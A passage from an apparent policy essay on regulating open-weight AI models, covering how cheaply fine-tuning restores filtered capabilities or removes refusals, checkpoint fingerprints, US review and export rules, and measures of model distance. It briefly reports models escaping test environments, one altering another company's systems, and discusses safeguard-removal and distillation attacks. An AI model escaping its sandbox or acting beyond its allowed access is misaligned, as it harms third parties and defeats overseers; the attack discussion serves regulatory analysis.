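Rosati and colleagues construct a model that has none of the relevant information and still recovers in a single update. Removing information may help in practice, but it can't by itself guarantee slow recovery.

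*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested leaving viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on most others, and the gap grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 14–24×10¹⁸ FLOP, at an estimated cost of $47–79.

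The compute needed to restore a model rose with its size and was about 4–5×10¹⁸ FLOP at 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times as large as their biggest would cost up to $8,000. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested, and many individuals could still afford $8,000.

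### Stating resistance as a cost

The next table puts three of these studies on the scale used for Model A, at $2 per chip-hour. The amount of training shown for O'Brien and colleagues is the longest attack they ran. For the other two studies, it is the amount after which the model matched an unfiltered one.

| Study | Defense | Parameters | Further training (FLOP) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
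| Glarou and Jaggi | filtering | 1 billion | 6×10¹⁴ | about 0.1 cents |
| Glarou and Jaggi | filtering and suppression | 1 billion | 1.3×10¹⁶ | about 2 cents |
| O'Brien and colleagues | filtering | 6.9 billion | 1.3×10¹⁹ | about $18 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | filtering | 3 billion | 1.4–2.4×10¹⁹ | about $19–33 |

The rows are not a ranking, since the subjects, model sizes and tests differ. Prices also vary, and Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of about $50 for the attack by O'Brien and colleagues assumes a rate of $5 an hour. But every figure is small, and O'Brien and colleagues call 300 million tokens "not a very large amount". Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

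Data may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset released with WMDP-Bio, and they report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that collecting good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The $18 of computing would then be a tiny part of the total cost. For viral proteins, however, most of the relevant data is already public, so computing is close to the whole cost. How well a filter protects a model therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to find the removed material elsewhere.

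These results are why a rule should be based on how much further training a safeguard can withstand. If enough training can defeat any safeguard, "this model is safe" is either false or too vague to test. A regulator can test the claim "this model withstands 300 million tokens of further training on this subject" by repeating the training. The regulator can also compare the cost of that training with a plausible attacker's budget, although choosing that budget is a separate problem.

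The claim needs to include what data and methods the testers used, what score would count as failure, and how much general ability the altered model must keep. The number of tokens alone is also a poor guide to training cost. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K2, on 305 million tokens would cost about $81, by the same arithmetic that gives $18 above.

### What a good test would include

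Casper and colleagues say that the field has no standard procedure for testing models under tampering. They call for tests with:

- a wide range of modifications, including pruning, quantization, merging and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as well as fine-tuning;
- many different settings and datasets for each attack, because a defense can hold under one and fail under another;
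- several measures of the attacker's effort, such as tokens, steps and compute.

Testing every combination is impractical, so they also want research into which attacks are redundant. Drawing on earlier critiques, *Fool's Gold* (2026) adds that testers should redesign their attacks for each defended model and state what kind of attacker they assume. A defense that stops an older standard attack may have been built specifically to stop that attack.

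Even a thorough test can only err in one direction. Let K be the lowest cost at which anyone could restore the dangerous ability while keeping the model useful. An evaluator tries some of the possible attacks and finds that the cheapest successful one costs K′. Since a cheaper one may exist among those that nobody tried,

K ≤ K′.

If every attempt to remove a safeguard fails, the evaluator learns only that those attacks fail at that level of effort. Any resistance figure should therefore be reported with the date and a list of the attacks tried, because better attacks can lower it after release.

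## Is it enough to regulate the released checkpoint?

Because tamper resistance is so hard to establish, a regulator might regulate only the file the developer publishes, without trying to predict how others will modify it. This is the simplest rule, and there is a good case for it.

### What an exact definition offers

A digital fingerprint can identify a checkpoint exactly. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a number 256 binary digits long. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same number. An evaluator who has tested Model A can publish its fingerprint, and anyone who downloads the weights can repeat the calculation to check that they have the tested file.

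Customers of a closed model can't make this check because they never receive the weights. They have to trust the company's word that the version answering them is the version somebody tested. In this respect, open-weight models are easier to regulate than closed ones. Outside researchers can also repeat a test on the same file years later, even if the developer has gone out of business.

The rule also gives the work to someone the regulator can find. The developer of a large model has the hardware to test it, knows what went into its training, and can fix or withhold it before release. Far more people modify models. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to a study that Gomes cites, and users were increasingly uploading adapted versions of existing ones. An agency could not test all of those, but it could test the major new releases, of which Mozilla's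 survey covered only sixteen.

### Changing one number

Changing any one of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, even by the smallest possible amount, gives the file a completely different fingerprint.

The effect of treating any altered file as a new checkpoint depends on the rule. If developers must test whatever they publish, this strict definition helps the regulator, because a developer who changes one weight after testing and publishes the result has broken the rule. But if the rule prohibits a particular file, anyone can evade it by changing one weight and sharing the new file.

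Changing the precision at which weights are stored causes the same problem, even when nobody is trying to evade the rule. Quantizing Kimi K3 to half a byte per weight instead of two would shrink it from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4 and replace practically every number in the file. Gomes notes that people run quantized models on consumer hardware with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, and that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models circulated in February 2026 with quantized versions for this use. A regulator could list the fingerprint of every version the developer publishes, but not of the versions other people will make.

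### What a test of the released file leaves out

MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed for instructions for making poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct. Still, even if the original model had refused the request in a test, a regulator could not have concluded that this copy would refuse it too.

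Tests of ability carry over better, because a skill that Model A truly lacks should still be missing after Change 1. But refusals can hide a skill from the evaluator. To test for hidden skills, the evaluator has to remove the refusals or ask the developer for a version that never had them. Either way, the evaluator is testing a different model from the released checkpoint.

### Pre-release review in the United States

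The US government's current system for reviewing models before release tests something close to the released checkpoint, but only for closed models. It began with Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

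The order states that it does not require a license to develop, publish or distribute models. It never mentions open weights, but the framework does. According to people briefed at the White House and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

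Outsiders can't check this, because the White House has kept the framework's text private. The public doesn't know which models are covered, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. In August, officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) in the Daily Signal. If they have since made that change, they have not announced it.

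Axios reports that officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This suits closed models fairly well, because the company that submits a checkpoint also decides which version its customers use and can replace that version if a fault appears later.

For an open-weight model, the same test would predict less about what people end up running, which may be one reason the framework excludes such models. But finding a fault before release matters more for an open model, because mistakes are harder to correct when nobody can recall the weights. The order's sequence of government first, trusted partners second and everyone else last could work for open models too. Trusted partners would have time to repair their software before the weights became public, much as Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights gave defenders time.

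### The export directive of June 12

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration forced two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, off the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export of the models and for access by any foreign person anywhere. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. A US company had reportedly warned the government that researchers had found a way around the models' guardrails, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

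Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On June 26, a second letter lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 at approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick then withdrew the June 12 controls entirely, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The models returned on July 1.

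The directive identified the models only by their product names. That was enough because Anthropic ran them itself and could switch them off. If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, the same directive could have stopped Anthropic's own service but not other people's copies, and the government would have had to decide which altered copies still counted as Fable 5.

The directive's legal basis was also doubtful. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model probably isn't such a release, because the user sends a prompt, receives an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was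 not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

The government could answer that users can distill a hosted model from its answers, so access to those answers is almost as good as access to the model. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, yet giving the compiled version to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive on June 23, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

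### Why published weights largely escape export controls

Model weights fit export law better than hosted access does. According to the Harvard essay, access to the weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model. Open-weight models might therefore seem easier to handle under export law than hosted ones.

But the export regulations have an exception for software that is already widely disseminated, which the essay connects to First Amendment values of free access to information. If weights were a controlled item, a developer could need a license to send them privately to one laboratory in Beijing, but could rely on the exception to post them publicly, where that laboratory could also download them. The exception makes sense for information that is harmless or already available, but it works badly for a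 new and dangerous model, because posting the weights makes them impossible to recall and also takes them largely outside the rules.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an export control specifically for model weights, but it covered only advanced closed models and exempted published weights and some models fine-tuned from them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also deleted the regulations' definition of "model weights", according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The government could presumably still send a company another letter like the one Anthropic received,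 but no entry on the control list is now specific to weights.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. An obvious candidate is computing power, which the November rule covers. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips deliver at their advertised speed.

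At the working speed assumed for Model A, 760 chips perform about 1.1×10²¹ operations an hour. They could carry out Change 1, removing the refusals, in under six minutes. Change 2, the specialization, would take about five months, and Change 3, the additional general training, more than four years. A limit at this level could seriously slow someone trying to improve a large model, but it would not stop someone from removing its refusals.

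### Should pre-release review cover open weights?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 should not be exempt from the tests its predecessor needs merely because Meta plans to release its weights. During a cybersecurity test, the predecessor, a closed model called Muse Spark 1.1, got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

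These examples support testing the released checkpoint, even if the test reveals nothing about copies with their safeguards removed. Muse Spark misbehaved without being modified. A company that downloads the next version and uses it as intended could encounter the same fault, and a test of the published file might find it. The case for testing is weaker for deliberate misuse, because someone intent on misuse will choose a modified copy. MacCarthy rightly replies that the possibility of removing safeguards is no reason to leave them out, but this doesn't make the test result more informative about modified copies.

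MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail review, enforced through the big cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face. He argues that even if people abroad still downloaded the weights, a ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies. That seems plausible for very large models, but less so for small ones, which people can share directly and run at home.

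A hosting site would also have to know which files the ban covers. If the government gave it only the original's fingerprint, anyone could still upload a quantized copy, because the copy's fingerprint would be different. If the government told it to remove altered versions too, the rule would cover more than the released checkpoint. Even MacCarthy's modest version of enforcement therefore needs a broader definition of what is banned.

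MacCarthy does not propose a general ban on open models, which he calls a terrible idea. An August 2026 article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push users around the world toward Chinese models. This is a good objection to a general ban, but a review that most models pass would have a much smaller effect. The risk depends on how long the review takes and how many models fail. MacCarthy would also apply the review to foreign models as a condition of access to the US market, which would remove one advantage for Chinese developers in the United States, though not elsewhere.

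### Is openness the right dividing line?

Gomes argues that restricting access to open models may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect, which he calls the open-weight paradox. Part of his argument draws on Qi and colleagues' ten-example fine-tuning attack, which worked on both closed and open models. Most commercial providers allow fine-tuning, so restricting open weights would leave this weakness in place.

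MacCarthy also points out that people can remove the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning or distillation, but he concludes that the possibility of removal can't justify exempting open models from safety review. The two positions are compatible, because Gomes opposes restrictions on access and MacCarthy is defending a review. Both also want safety testing before release. If fine-tuning makes a closed model dangerous, that is a reason to test its fine-tuned versions too, and open models still need testing.

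But the comparison has limits. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the training runs on the host's computers, so the host can inspect the training data, test the result, watch how the customer uses it and close the account. These checks can fail, as they did for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The host can then improve them for every customer, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only improve its next release.

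Distillation leaves the closed model's safeguards in place but produces a second model that may have none. It requires a large number of answers from the closed model, and the host may notice someone collecting them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) says that Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts in October 2026 and changed its service in response. One change stopped users from editing conversation history, which limited their ability to extract the model's reasoning. A developer has no equivalent defense once another laboratory has downloaded the model's weights.

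The directive on Mythos and Fable showed how much control a host keeps. Anthropic could shut out every user of both models and later restore access for some of them. The reply shows that closed models aren't safe from modification, but openness still matters because publishing the weights gives up most of the ability to monitor, correct or stop a model after release.

Some cases fall between open and closed, such as a closed model with a permissive fine-tuning service or weights shared with a few vetted partners. *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025) proposes replacing the open/closed split with "differential openness". A regulator could use such a scheme to decide how far to trust a checkpoint test, relying on it a lot when the host keeps control of the model and less as the host gives control away.

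Gomes also argues that restrictions drive people toward less visible alternatives, such as unapproved tools, smuggled chips and providers in countries with weaker rules. He adds that open weights are one of the few ways for many countries to have their own AI system, citing a 2024 study in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips. His evidence that restrictions push people toward less visible alternatives is indirect, because it shows people evading other restrictions and doesn't measure what happens when a government restricts open weights. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

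Gomes would keep weights open and put controls in the hardware. For example, chips could generate proof of the kind of work they run, and computing without that proof would be limited. This might catch large training runs, but to catch Change 1, the limit would have to be below 69 chip-hours, which would also affect a great deal of ordinary research. These controls would also miss the many chips already in use without the feature, a transition problem Gomes acknowledges.

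### Would a license to publish weights violate free speech?

The June order avoids a constitutional question by disclaiming any licensing requirement. If Congress did require a license to publish weights, a developer could challenge it as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before publication. The First Amendment makes such rules especially hard to defend, though it is unsettled whether it protects weights at all.

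In the best-known precedent, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Export rules required the State Department's permission, which it refused for both. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that source code was speech, just as the paper was. An article in Lawfare recounts the case but argues against giving weights the same protection. People write source code and other people can read it, which is much harder to say of trillions of numbers produced by training.

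Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these. It points out that a chatbot may say Paul was the best Beatle even if everyone at the company that made it disagrees, so its answers are not easily understood as messages from one person to another. But it accepts that the First Amendment may limit some laws about weights and outputs.

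Given this uncertainty, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. Older cases suggest what these could look like. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a court, and that the censor carry the burden of proof. The current voluntary framework has classified thresholds and no published text, so it would be hard to defend by that standard if it became mandatory.

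A licensing rule would be easier to defend if it defined exactly what it covers. If the license covers one identified file, the developer and the court both know what the government wants to stop. Refusing a license because of what strangers might later make from the file is much harder to justify, because the government would be suppressing a publication over other people's future conduct. A duty to test a model and report the results would be easier to defend than a license, because the developer could still publish, although forcing a company to disclose information can also raise free-speech objections.

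## Can a rule cover the models close to a checkpoint?

Quantizing a model gives its file a new fingerprint but usually leaves its behavior almost unchanged. A regulator who doesn't want to treat the quantized version as a different model could write a rule that covers the released checkpoint and every model close to it. The rule would need a measure of distance, D, and a limit, d.

The reason for calling a modified model close is to reuse what evaluators learned about the original. Let r(θ) be the risk that a model θ poses, and let ε be a small increase in risk that the regulator is willing to ignore. A good choice of D and d would guarantee that

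if D(θ, θ₀) ≤ d, then r(θ) ≤ r(θ₀) + ε.

Removing a model's refusals is the hardest case because it changes the model very little by most measures but can greatly increase the risk.

### Weights, compute, data and money

When two models have the same shape, an evaluator can easily measure the distance between their weights by subtracting one file from the other, number by number, and adding up the differences. But the total is a poor guide to behavior. Someone could swap two of a model's internal units along with all their connections, which would change thousands of numbers and leave every answer the same. Subtraction is also impossible when the models have different shapes, as when someone distills a large model into a small one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) prefer to compare what models do, partly because this works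 for models with different designs or private weights.

Compute measures the effort put into a modification, and companies can calculate it from records they already keep. The EU's guidelines use it, with a threshold of one-third of the original training compute. But compute can be a poor guide to how much a modification changes the model. Removing Model A's refusals took a tiny fraction of the original compute, while a failed training run might use far more and leave the model much as it was.

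The amount of fine-tuning data has the same weakness. Ten examples were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo, while a company might fine-tune a model on millions of words of product manuals with little effect on its other behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring the variety of the data as well as its amount.

Measuring closeness in money creates another problem because prices change. Change 3, the additional general training, costs about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour and about $76 million at $2.74, the price people were paying in 2026. Under a $60 million limit, the resulting model would count as close only at the lower price.

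| Measure | Removing refusals | Quantizing | Specializing in one field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that end up different | up to nearly all | nearly all | up to nearly all |
| Compute | very little | very little | often a lot |
| Data | as few as ten examples | often none | often a lot |
| Money | little | very little | often a lot |
| Abilities | the same or slightly worse | meant to stay the same | better in the field, perhaps worse elsewhere |
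| Willingness to help with harm | much greater | meant to stay the same | may rise by accident |

Only the last row clearly distinguishes removing refusals from the two ordinary changes, and an evaluator can fill in that row only by testing the model's behavior.

### Capability profiles

In their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues use behavior to decide whether a modified general-purpose model is a new one under the AI Act. A new storage format doesn't count as a change, and neither do different chips that give the same output. Better prompts, tools and agent software don't count either, because they don't change the model itself.

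Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles. A profile is a short list of scores, each for one broad kind of ability. For each score, the evaluator gives the model tasks graded by difficulty and works out the level it can handle. Their profiles cover four cognitive domains, taken from a companion study on how to decide whether a model is general-purpose. An evaluator who has already done that assessment can reuse the results.

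If the original model has scores C₁ to C₄ and the altered one has C′₁ to C′₄, there are two obvious ways to turn the differences into a single number. The L1 distance adds them up:

d₁ = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + |C₃ − C′₃| + |C₄ − C′₄|.

The L∞ distance takes only the largest:

d∞ = the greatest of the four values |Cᵢ − C′ᵢ|.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it counts every change and keeps track of successive ones. Suppose one person raises a model's first score by 0.5 and the next person raises its second score by 0.5. The L1 distance from the original grows from 0.5 to 1.0, while the L∞ distance stays at 0.5. (The L1 distances of separate steps no longer add up if a later step reverses an earlier one.)

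### Four scores for Model A

The next table gives invented scores for Model A and the three altered versions. In this example, Change 2 specializes the model in reading old land registers, which raises one score a lot and lowers the others slightly.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | L1 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Change 1: remove refusals | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
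| Change 2: specialize in land registers | 2.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Change 3: continue general training | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

With a limit of 1, Changes 2 and 3 both count as new models under the L1 distance, but only Change 2 does under the L∞ distance. Under either measure, the model without refusals is at distance zero and counts as Model A, although it will now help with requests that Model A refused. The archive that reads land registers may have to pay for a new evaluation.

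Profiles can also miss a dangerous gain in ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that profiles suit a rule about broad changes, but not one meant to catch a model that has improved at a few specific tasks. That is reasonable for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, which was their question, but it leaves a serious gap for safety. A large gain in one dangerous skill, such as the one GLM-5.3 made in finding software flaws, might barely change a score for a whole cognitive domain.

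Both distances also measure the size of a change but not its direction. A developer who removes a model's knowledge of pathogens moves it as far as one who adds the same amount. This makes sense for deciding whether two models are the same, but a safety rule could count only the changes that add risk.

### Comparing answers one at a time

The alternative is to give both models the same multiple-choice questions and see how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading for good models. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of the questions by chance. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

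κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. For one question, this is the sum of p₁(i) × p₂(i) over all options i, where p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the two models' probabilities for option i. The evaluator then averages these sums over all questions.

The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

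c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1).

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and n is the number of options in a question. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, assuming each model spreads its errors evenly across the wrong options.

CAPA runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often. A score of 1 means both are always certain of the same option. A rule based on CAPA would treat an altered model as new if its score fell below some limit.

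Suppose Model A and an altered version each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 95. If each choice counts as a probability of 1, then c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653, and κ = (0.95 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.86.

Using the full probabilities makes the limit harder to set, because a model can score below 1 against an exact copy of itself. If Model A gave 80% probability to the right option on every question and split the other 20% evenly, c_obs would also be 0.653, and the copy would score 0. A regulator would therefore need to compare the original with itself before choosing a limit. Counting only the chosen answers avoids this problem, but Pacchiardi and colleagues report that it is less predictive of how models behave in later use.

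CAPA and capability profiles often differ on how similar two models are. Two models can have the same profile but make different mistakes, which lowers CAPA. An altered model can also match the original on every easy question and do much better at the next level of difficulty, which changes its profile a lot even though few of its answers have changed.

Whether CAPA detects missing refusals depends on how the evaluator sets up the test. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend rescaling the probabilities of the listed options so that they add up to 1, which ignores any other response, including a refusal. Change 1 could then go unnoticed even on questions about weapons. The evaluator could instead use two options, refusing and complying. Suppose Model A refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and the altered version refuses only two of those 95 and none of the other five. The models then agree on just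 seven requests, and κ is about 0, which means they agree about as often as they would by chance.

So comparing answers can catch the change that profiles miss, if the evaluator chooses the right questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues still prefer profiles, because results from individual answers depend heavily on which benchmark is used, and covering everything a general-purpose model does would take an impractical number of them. But a regulator worried about a few specific dangers doesn't need to cover everything, and they accept that comparing answers can be limited to a single field.

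### Similar models that are unrelated

Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable. Two models that rival companies trained from scratch could therefore fall within the limit. To avoid covering such independently trained models, a rule about close models would need a second condition, that the modifier started from the released checkpoint.

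Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model). An evaluator who used Model A to grade a version of Model A should therefore expect generous marks.

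### Adding propensities to the profile

A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Examples include refusing harmful requests and flattering the user. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest a profile that includes both capabilities and propensities, but leave the details to future work.

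The simplest version adds a fifth term to the L1 distance:

d = d₁ + w × |P − P′|,

where P and P′ are the shares of harmful requests that the two models refuse, and w is a weight. If Model A refuses 95% and the altered version refuses 2%, the difference is 0.93. With w = 1, the model without refusals is at distance 0.93, still inside a limit of 1 and closer to Model A than the land-register model at 1.8. With w = 5 it is at 4.65 and by far the most distant of the three. Nothing in the measurements tells the regulator which weight to use.

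Setting separate limits for abilities and refusals would avoid the need for a weight. An altered model could count as new if its abilities changed by more than 1 or if its refusal rate fell by more than, say, ten percentage points. Ordinary companies would sometimes cross the second limit by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. That seems acceptable, because a company should find out if its model has become less likely to refuse.

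Refusal rates are also harder to measure than abilities because they depend on the reason given for a request, as the Tech Against Terrorism test showed. A regulator would have to word the requests identically for two models to compare them fairly, and keep some requests secret so that nobody could train a model to refuse only the ones in the test.

### Calibrating the cheap measures

An agency can't run a full set of tests on every altered model, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, which are easier measurements that might predict the change in behavior. They list the money and compute used for the alteration, the amount and variety of data, and the alteration's "strength", such as how many parameters changed or how far the modifier lowered the precision. A regulator could use the figure itself or compare it with the size or training cost of the original model. For quantization,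 they think only strength is informative.

No single conversion from proxy to behavior will work for every method. LoRA, for example, needs less compute than full fine-tuning. Direction matters too, because adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose a separate set of experiments for each method:

1. Choose the measurements that describe the alteration.
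2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to several models.
4. Measure how far each altered model's capability profile has moved from the original's.
5. If the measurements predict the movement well enough, convert the limit on capability distance into a limit on the proxy.

For quantization, they suggest storing GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and comparing the profiles. If a given precision reliably kept a model within the limit, a company could quantize to that precision without testing the result. They expect a few popular methods to account for most altered models, so a regulator could start with those.

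The study contains no results from these experiments. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as LLaMA-7B, so a regulator would also need to repeat them on much larger models before trusting the limits. A more basic problem is that step 4 measures only capabilities, so even a perfect proxy for capability distance would be zero for Change 1. For a safety rule, the experiments would also have to measure refusals and specific dangerous skills.

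Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a number for any of these limits. They regard the choice as mostly one of policy and law, and say it may also require data they didn't have on how many altered models would count as new at each possible limit. The limit has to be above zero, since even the same model varies somewhat from one run to the next. A lower limit makes more people repeat evaluations, while a higher one lets more altered models rely on old evaluations. They were right not to present that trade-off as a technical finding, but leaving the limits open means the EU can't turn the study into a rule without further work.

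### Approving a range of versions in advance

The AI Act takes another approach to what it calls high-risk AI systems, such as safety components in some products and software that screens job applicants. The provider must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, counts a change as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. In effect, one assessment can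 cover a set of versions, including some that don't exist yet.

Not having to reassess every update saves a lot of time. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, reports that assessing a medical device in Spain takes 6 to 12 months on average, and that some assessments now take 18. A provider that had to repeat this for every update could release very few.

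CERRE notes that EU product rules don't require a provider to repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect, so a new assessment can build on the earlier one.

CERRE also points out that providers choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition means more testing at the start and fewer reassessments later. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as loosely as the assessor will accept.

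In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor has had a recruitment tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If a retailer starts using the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, that is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the retailer only retrained the tool each year on the latest applications, even though this might change how accurate it is for different demographic groups.

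An approved change to one system can also cause problems in others that rely on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates how risky an operation will be, and its provider updates it under a plan declared in advance. Two other systems, one advising on anesthetic doses and one monitoring for complications, use that estimate. After the update, they may receive values outside the range their own providers tested, although nobody has modified them. Small updates can also add up, so CERRE suggests that the EU consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor changes amounts to a substantial one.

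Nobody knows yet how well this will work. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, still contains the provision on predetermined changes. The high-risk rules start to apply on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

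### Changes that nobody planned

Advance approval suits a provider that makes the changes itself. Such a provider can commit to a plan because it chooses the new data, can test each update before release, and can hold back any version outside the approved range. The developer of an open-weight model would have to predict the changes made by strangers, who may never have read the plan and don't have to follow it.

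Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether the idea of substantial modification could carry over to general-purpose models. Much of it doesn't, because these models have no single intended purpose that a modifier could alter, and asking whether a change affects compliance doesn't help to decide whether the altered model is a new one. The part about foreseen changes looks more promising, because a developer could anticipate certain kinds and amounts of fine-tuning and take measures to keep the model compliant afterwards.

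For that, the developer would need a bound on behavior, a guarantee of the form

D(θ, θ₀) ≤ f(F) for every θ that anyone can make from θ₀ with an amount F of fine-tuning.

Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that bounds the effect of fine-tuning, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. The effect depends on the data, and in general nobody can work it out before seeing the data. The team's own calibration experiments wouldn't provide a bound, because they would show what a method usually does to a model with the datasets the experimenters tried, whereas a bound has to hold for the worst dataset anyone might choose.

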